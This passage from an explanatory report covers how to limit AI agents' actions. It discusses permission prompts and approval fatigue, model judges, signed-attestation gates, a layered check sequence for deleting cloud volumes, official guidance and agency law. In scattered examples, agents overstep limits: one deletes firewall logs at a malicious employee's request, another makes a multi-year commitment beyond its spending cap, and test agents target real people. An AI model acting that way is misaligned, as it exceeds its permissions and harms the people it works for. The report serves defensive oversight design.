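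Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research company, to do coding work with an agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

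Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them, made the testers worse at catching dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But fatigue was not the main problem, because they missed about 83% even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts is therefore unlikely, on its own, to get people to catch most dangerous commands.

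A second check by people like these testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode. They refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no live system or data to lose. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support making auto mode the default, a change it made for new sessions on most plans from August 14, 2026. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

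Data from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

People also switch off checks that bother them. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let the agent run essentially any code without asking. Auto mode ignores such rules so that the most dangerous commands still reach the judge.

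### Asking fewer and better questions

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may simply give people more to disagree with, but it also describes the intended result, which is easier to evaluate than a line of code.

Irreversibility is one criterion for deciding which actions a person should review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. A rule requiring human approval only for irreversible calls would therefore apply to about eight in every 1,000. However, Claude classified the calls from limited context, and almost half were for software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo. An agent that sends messages and makes payments would need approval far more often.

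The same study estimates that 73% of calls had some human involvement, and treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%), where mistakes are harder to spot, than for simple ones (87%).

New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring and argues against requiring approval for every action. That is reasonable for writing code, which a user can stop and correct. But a user can't stop a deletion that takes less than a second, so irreversible actions must be checked before they happen.

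### Independent evidence before an irreversible act

Approval is more useful if the person or program giving it has evidence to check. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, borrows a method that institutions already use for doctors and finance officers. Before a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug, institutions require a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, but they don't monitor how the doctor thinks.

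In the version for agents, the agent may plan as it likes but can't carry out certain high-risk acts by itself:

1. The agent declares the act it wants to perform. A central program, the hub, returns a unique identifier for the request and a list of facts that need confirmation.
2. The agent asks a separate service about each fact. Each service checks its fact and returns an attestation, a signed statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time.
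3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. If anything is missing, it refuses.
4. If the rule is satisfied, the hub performs the act or gives the agent a narrow credential for it, and logs the decision with its evidence.

The agent can't forge an attestation because it doesn't have the services' signing keys, and it can't reuse one from an earlier request because its identifier wouldn't match the new request. In one example, an agent can release new software only after a testing service confirms that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, a review service confirms that two people approved the change, and a security scanner reports no serious flaws.

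The method depends on who runs the attesting services, which Salfeld-Nebgen requires to be independent of the agent and of each other. For a prescription, suitable bodies already exist, such as the licensing authority. Inside a company, different teams would have to run the services, and neither the agent nor the team that operates it should be able to change them or use their keys. A company with a single administrator can't provide this separation alone, though it might use its cloud provider to confirm some facts, such as whether a snapshot exists.

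A valid signature shows which service made a statement, but not that the statement is true. A fact can also change between the check and the act. An expiry time limits this risk, and a last check just before the act reduces it further. Somebody still has to decide which acts need evidence. An agent can also pursue a harmful goal through a series of acts that each have the right evidence. If some of the signed statements come from a colleague who clicks "confirm" 50 times a day, approval fatigue returns.

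Salfeld-Nebgen presents a working prototype but reports no error rates. The method is too slow for routine calls and makes most sense when the decision to allow an action depends on a fact the agent's own software can't access.

### The order of checks for one deletion

When several monitors run together, an act goes ahead only if all of them allow it, so a deployer can enforce each limit separately. Schneider recommends using several simple policies because they are easier to understand than one large one. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in current agents, with narrow credentials and spending caps, then trial runs and compensating steps, and human approval for irreversible acts.

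Fast, definite checks should come first so that slow model judges and busy people review only the actions that remain. If each check can only allow or refuse an action, and nothing changes between checks, this order saves time and effort without changing the result.

Suppose the agent in the cloud-bill example proposes to delete one unattached volume. Before the task began, the company gave it a credential for the test project only, stated in the task that it may delete unattached volumes there, and put the snapshots in an account it can't access. The checks could run in this order:

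1. **List.** The gate confirms that the agent is using the provider's delete tool and that the call names exactly one volume. It refuses typed commands.
2. **Scope.** The provider confirms that the credential is still valid and covers this volume.
3. **Threshold.** The gate adds one to the number of deletions. After every ten, it pauses until a person has reviewed the batch.
4. **Reversibility.** The gate requires a signed statement from the storage team's inspection program that the volume holds no unique records. If there is no such statement, it refers the deletion to a person, and notes whether a tested snapshot exists.
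5. **Judgement.** A model judge compares the deletion with the manager's request, and refers it to a person if the request doesn't clearly cover it.
6. **Approval.** A person decides on anything that steps 4 and 5 have referred. No answer counts as a refusal.
7. **Execution.** The provider checks that the volume is still unattached, in case a colleague has started using it, and deletes it. The gate logs the result, or takes one off the count if the deletion did not happen.

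The judge and the person can't overrule the first two checks. If the manager wants the agent to delete a production volume, somebody has to issue a new credential, which is a more deliberate step than clicking "approve". Claude Code's judge is similarly designed never to approve data leaks, so a user has to leave auto mode to go ahead.

For 47 of the 48 test volumes, the inspection finds no unique records and the deletion goes through. This saves 47 × $40 = $1,880 a month, or almost 16% of the bill. For the other volume, a person is asked whether to delete the only copy of some records, which is much harder to approve by reflex than the 48th identical prompt. The company has to answer five questions, one about this volume and four about batches, instead of 48.

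The main remaining danger is a mistake in the inspection. If the program overlooks the unique records, the list, the credential and the count will all allow the deletion, and the judge won't have the information to catch the mistake. The company can protect itself by also keeping snapshots for a few months, though storing them costs money.

### The four limits compared

A gate needs different information to enforce each limit, and each goes wrong in its own way:

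| Limit | What the gate must know | When it can check | Typical wrong permission | Typical wrong refusal | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted-action list | The tool and its arguments | Before each call | An allowed delete tool erases the only copy of a record | The task needs a harmless tool that nobody listed | Revise the list when tools or tasks change |
| Scope limit | Which systems, data and people the act affects, when, and why | Before each call, though purpose needs judgement | The agent destroys something valuable inside the boundary | A useful, harmless change lies just outside it | Renew credentials, test the boundary and track who owns what |
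| Consequence threshold | The size of the effect and the total so far | Before the call if the size is known, otherwise only afterwards | Many small acts add up to harm that nobody is counting | A large batch of harmless changes exceeds the ceiling | Adjust the ceilings and add new quantities to count |
| Reversibility rule | Who can restore the earlier state, how, and until when | Restore tests before the task, evidence of them before each call | The backup turns out to be incomplete, expired or deleted | A customer is entitled to a return that the shop can't undo | Repeat the restore tests and relabel tools that change |

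## What official guidance and the law ask for

Most official texts specifically about AI agents are advisory, so a company can usually choose which of the four limits to adopt. But customers can write the advice into contracts, and a court deciding whether a company was careless may consider what public bodies recommended at the time.

### Scope and reversibility as measures of risk

Singapore launched its framework for agents on January 22, 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. It published the latest edition, version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May and updated it in June.

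IMDA tells organisations to assess how likely an agent is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Severity depends partly on the scope of the agent's actions, such as whether it can change data or only read it, and on how easily those actions can be reversed. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but it can't easily take back an email to outsiders. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

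The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data its task needs, and limit what it can affect, for example by running it in an isolated environment. IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary code to instructions in a prompt. It also says an agent's permissions should expire, and that users should not grant an agent more access than they have themselves.

IMDA says people should approve high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual ones, such as an attempt to open a database outside the agent's work. Users can also set their own thresholds, such as an amount above which a purchase needs approval. IMDA therefore uses all four kinds of limit, but it sets no amounts and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

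The Five Eyes countries took a more cautious position on May 1, 2026. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It says that until security methods mature, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly, and put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency.

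In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee is not in the IT group that has the right to do so. Narrower access would have prevented the deletion. So would holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which the agencies also recommend.

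### Two companies that combined the limits

IMDA includes case studies of how companies apply its advice. These are the companies' own accounts and give no error rates, but they are specific enough to assess.

Dayos, a software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

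The fully automated group includes requests for access, and mistakes with these can cause lasting damage. If the agent wrongly gives an employee access to salary records, withdrawing the access doesn't erase what the employee has read. Dayos overlooks this when it reasons that mistakes in this group do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. The agent does ask the user to confirm its proposal, but someone who has requested access has an incentive to say yes. Under Waghmare and Sufi's stricter classes, every change of access rights is referred to a person for a decision.

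Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. A protected part of the computer's hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. It also hides salaries and account numbers from the agent. The credential combines a scope limit with a consequence threshold, but a cap on the total would not by itself catch a payment to the wrong employee.

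Terminal 3 describes its payroll as high-stakes and full of sensitive personal data. IMDA presents the company's payroll agent as an example of good controls, but the Five Eyes advice, taken literally, is not to use an agent for this task.

### Where the guidance still relies on lists

The Five Eyes agencies warn that incomplete or outdated allow lists can give agents access to resources and commands they were never meant to have. They still recommend using deny lists and restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks that these are secure. The warning and the recommendations are compatible if somebody keeps the lists up to date. Approving a particular version helps when a supplier changes what a tool does, but a customer may be unable to keep the old version if the tool runs on the supplier's server.

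The agencies also recommend rechecking authorisation at every request. A permission that was correct when the agent started may be wrong an hour later, and an attacker can exploit the outdated permission.

IMDA tells organisations to let agents interact only with MCP servers on a trusted list. This limit is much coarser than a list of tool calls, because a trusted server can add tools that nobody has reviewed. IMDA also suggests refusing new actions that no approval policy covers. For an agent that writes its own tools, this could block almost everything unless the policy describes effects, such as deleting data from the test project, rather than particular commands.

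Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how a company might cover gaps in a list of permitted actions. A developer may have approved a command pattern for downloading documentation. If a later command fits the pattern but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This helps only if its monitoring flags the later command as suspicious.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, started with lists. It first gave coding agents to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without any MCP servers. It is now expanding access, with a list of approved servers. To ease the burden on human approvers, it also lets users run agents in sandboxes, where a boundary around the agent replaces approval for some commands.

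OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. It lists dangers rather than permitted actions. They include tool misuse, in which an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way, and the abuse of identities and privileges. Using an approved delete tool to destroy the only copy of a record could count as tool misuse.

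### NIST and the intended scope of a task

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on standards for agents in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026), the programme covers identity, security and how agents work with other systems.

Fisher's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) made NIST's case for giving agents their own identities. As @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* explains, NIST objects to agents borrowing their users' credentials because investigators then can't easily tell who did what. NIST also warns that constant approval requests cause approval fatigue. One alternative it describes is a "flight plan", which sets out in advance what an agent may do. A person then makes the decision at the start, when they can consider the task as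 a whole.

NIST followed this in October with ten principles for agent identity, published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for human involvement when the stakes rise. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to attempt, which is the reason for putting a gate outside the model. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet every principle, so the principles are partly a plan for future work.

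The same month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives advice on incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, as an executive order has required federal agencies to do since September. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must define the intended scope of the task or ensure human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit.

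Under this definition, an agent can cause an incident without breaking into anything. The agents in AISI's tests used the internet access they had been given to target real people and organisations, which would probably qualify. Prompt injection attacks don't qualify because the attacker has instructed the agent, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Some harmful mistakes don't qualify either. If the agent in the cloud-bill example deletes the irreplaceable volume in the test project, the company loses $200,000 of records, but this isn't a control incident because the agent stayed within its instructions.

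The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend a strict list of permitted network connections, with any necessary access going through a monitored gateway. A list of destinations is easier to maintain than a list of actions, because an agent usually needs to contact only a few places, however many scripts it writes.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

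The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but it has no separate category for agents. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for listed uses such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. An intended purpose resembles the purpose dimension of a scope limit, except that the provider defines it for the whole product, not for each task.

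The concept works well for a product with one job, but a general office agent can do thousands, and nobody knows which one it will do until a user makes a request. Suppose a manager asks an agent sold for scheduling and paperwork to "get this vacancy filled". The agent first books interviews, which may count as a narrow procedural task that the Act exempts from the high-risk rules. It then ranks the applicants by their CVs, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

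If the manager had asked for the ranking, the company might have changed the system's intended purpose. Under the Act, a company whose change makes the system high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. If the agent ranked the applicants without being asked, it is less clear who changed the purpose. The provider can reduce this uncertainty by excluding such uses in its instructions. The company can then enforce the exclusion with a scope limit, such as denying the agent access to CVs.

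### Human oversight of a system that acts

The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, but the duty is harder to meet when the system takes an action instead of recommending one. A recruiter can ignore a recommendation to reject an applicant but can't unsend a rejection letter. A provider could meet the duty by requiring approval before the letter goes out, or by holding letters in a queue where the recruiter can still cancel them.

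The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An ordinary agent that cuts cloud bills would probably not be high-risk even then.

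| Text | Limits it mainly uses | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | All four, with amounts left to the organisation | Advice |
| ASD's ACSC and its partners | Lists of tools, narrow access, approval for acts that are hard to reverse | Advice |
| OWASP | A list of risks to guard against | Advice from a non-profit |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Intended task scope and a list of network destinations | Advice |
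| EU AI Act | Intended purpose and human oversight | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| US market access rule | Preset credit and capital thresholds | Binding on brokers with market access |

Only the rule in the last row, which covers trading systems in general, legally requires limits on amounts. A securities regulator can require them because every order has a price and a quantity. A regulator of all agents would have no common unit for comparing a deleted file, a leaked secret and a cancelled appointment.

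### Precise rules and general standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice to deployers, because they can either specify forbidden conduct in advance or state a general aim and let someone judge each case. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because it leaves a court to decide afterwards what was too fast.

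Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to study the conduct first, but standards usually take more work to apply, both for people working out what they may do and for the courts. Kaplow therefore argued that rules tend to be better for conduct that occurs often, since the work of writing a rule is done once and serves many cases. He argued that standards tend to be better for rare and varied conduct, where a lawmaker writing rules would waste effort on cases that never arise.

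Agents act often but in new ways, so the two halves of this argument seem to point in opposite directions. A simplified calculation helps to resolve this. Suppose an agent takes N actions of k different kinds. Writing a rule for one kind costs F, and judging one action individually costs c more than checking it against a rule. Rules are cheaper overall if:

k × F < N × c, or equivalently N / k > F / c

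N / k is the average number of actions of each kind. With invented figures of $200 to write a rule and $2 to judge an action, rules are cheaper if each kind occurs more than 100 times on average:

| Actions | Kinds | Cost of rules | Cost of judging each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

A large number of actions is therefore a reason to prefer rules only if the actions repeat, and how often they repeat depends on how the rules classify them. An agent can erase a volume with a delete tool, a typed command, a script or a retention schedule. A permitted-action list treats these as four kinds of action, and the agent may find a fifth, whereas a rule against losing data in the production project treats them all as one. So scope limits and consequence thresholds can be as precise as a list while covering methods nobody foresaw.

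Some limits, such as a ban on tactless emails, can't be made this precise, so a person or a model has to judge.

Model judges also make standards much cheaper to apply. If judging an action cost one cent instead of $2, rules would be cheaper only for kinds of action that occurred more than 20,000 times on average. But this calculation leaves out mistakes, and one deletion that a judge wrongly allows could cost more than writing hundreds of rules. A deployer should therefore write precise rules about effects for the most damaging actions, even rare ones, and use judgement where mistakes would do less damage.

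Kaplow also points out that a court's first decision under a standard can become a precedent, which makes the standard more like a rule for later cases. A deployer can similarly study repeated approvals and write a rule that covers them. The rule should be no wider than the approved cases, whereas many Claude Code users had rules that approved almost any code.

### Actual and apparent authority

A limit that a company sets for its AI agent may not protect the company from claims by people the agent deals with. The law has long faced this problem with human agents. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal, and can create obligations for the principal.

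The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a summary of US law that courts often consult but don't have to follow. Under its definitions, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Apparent authority exists if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and this belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

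Suppose a company appoints a purchasing manager and privately tells her not to spend more than $10,000 on one order. She orders $15,000 worth of goods from a supplier who knows her position but not her limit. She had no actual authority for the order, but if purchasing managers in that trade normally place orders of this size, she probably had apparent authority. The company would then have to pay the supplier, though it might have a claim against her.

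In the English case *Panorama Developments v Fidelis Furnishing Fabrics* (1971), a company secretary hired cars in the company's name, supposedly for business, and used them himself. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay, because a hire firm could reasonably assume that a company secretary had authority to make such contracts.

Private limits don't bind outsiders in these cases because the principal is better placed to prevent the problem. The principal chose the agent and could have announced the limit, while the outsider had no way to find out about it. The outsider is protected only as long as it is reasonable to believe the agent has authority, so a supplier who has seen the $10,000 limit in writing can't rely on the manager's title for a $15,000 order.

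### Software that makes contracts

An AI agent doesn't fit these definitions exactly because it is not a legal person. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Apparent authority is therefore at best an analogy, but the result may be similar because a court can attribute the program's acts directly to its user.

US law allows software to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all states have adopted, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The drafters finished the act in 1999 with much simpler programs in mind, so it leaves open how a court should treat an agent that decided for itself how to do a task and ignored its instructions.

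In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct policy, but the tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its site and that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot. The decision rested on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority, and doesn't bind other courts. But it suggests that a company can't avoid responsibility just by showing that its software departed from its policy.

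*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, deals more directly with undoing an agent's acts. After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made several trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine easily reversed them the next day. The court held that this broke its contract with B2C2, the trader that had gained, because the exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible. It rejected Quoine's defence of mistake after examining what B2C2's programmer had known and intended. That method suits a program that follows fixed steps, but is harder to apply to a language model whose choices no programmer specified.

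A rule based on reversibility therefore has to cover legal obstacles to undoing an action as well as technical ones. A company may have a complete record of the earlier state and the access to restore it, but no right to do so without the other party's consent.

A deployer can protect itself from unwanted contracts by blocking the agent's order, since a seller can't rely on an order it never receives, or by making the agent's limits visible to the seller. AP2's mandates could help with the second, because a seller who has seen a $200 spending limit has no good reason to believe that the agent may spend $500. An instruction in the agent's prompt neither blocks the order nor shows the seller the limit. The deployer also can't recover its losses from the software as it might from an employee, so it should check how much compensation its contract with the agent's supplier allows.

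### A discount on the cloud bill

In the cloud-bill example, suppose the provider offers 20% off to customers who commit to their current usage for three years, and the agent accepts with one click. The bill falls from $12,000 to $9,600 a month, which meets the target exactly, and the agent deletes no volumes. But the company now owes $345,600 over three years (36 × $9,600), even if it stops needing the service next year.

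The manager had told the agent not to commit the company to more than $50,000, but the provider saw only an order from an account that the company had authorised to buy services. A court might well hold the company to the contract, depending on the provider's terms and the local law.

The company could have used a credential without purchasing rights, or asked the provider to require a second person to confirm long commitments. It could also have set its gate to count the full $345,600 against the limit instead of the change in the monthly bill, which would have looked like a saving.
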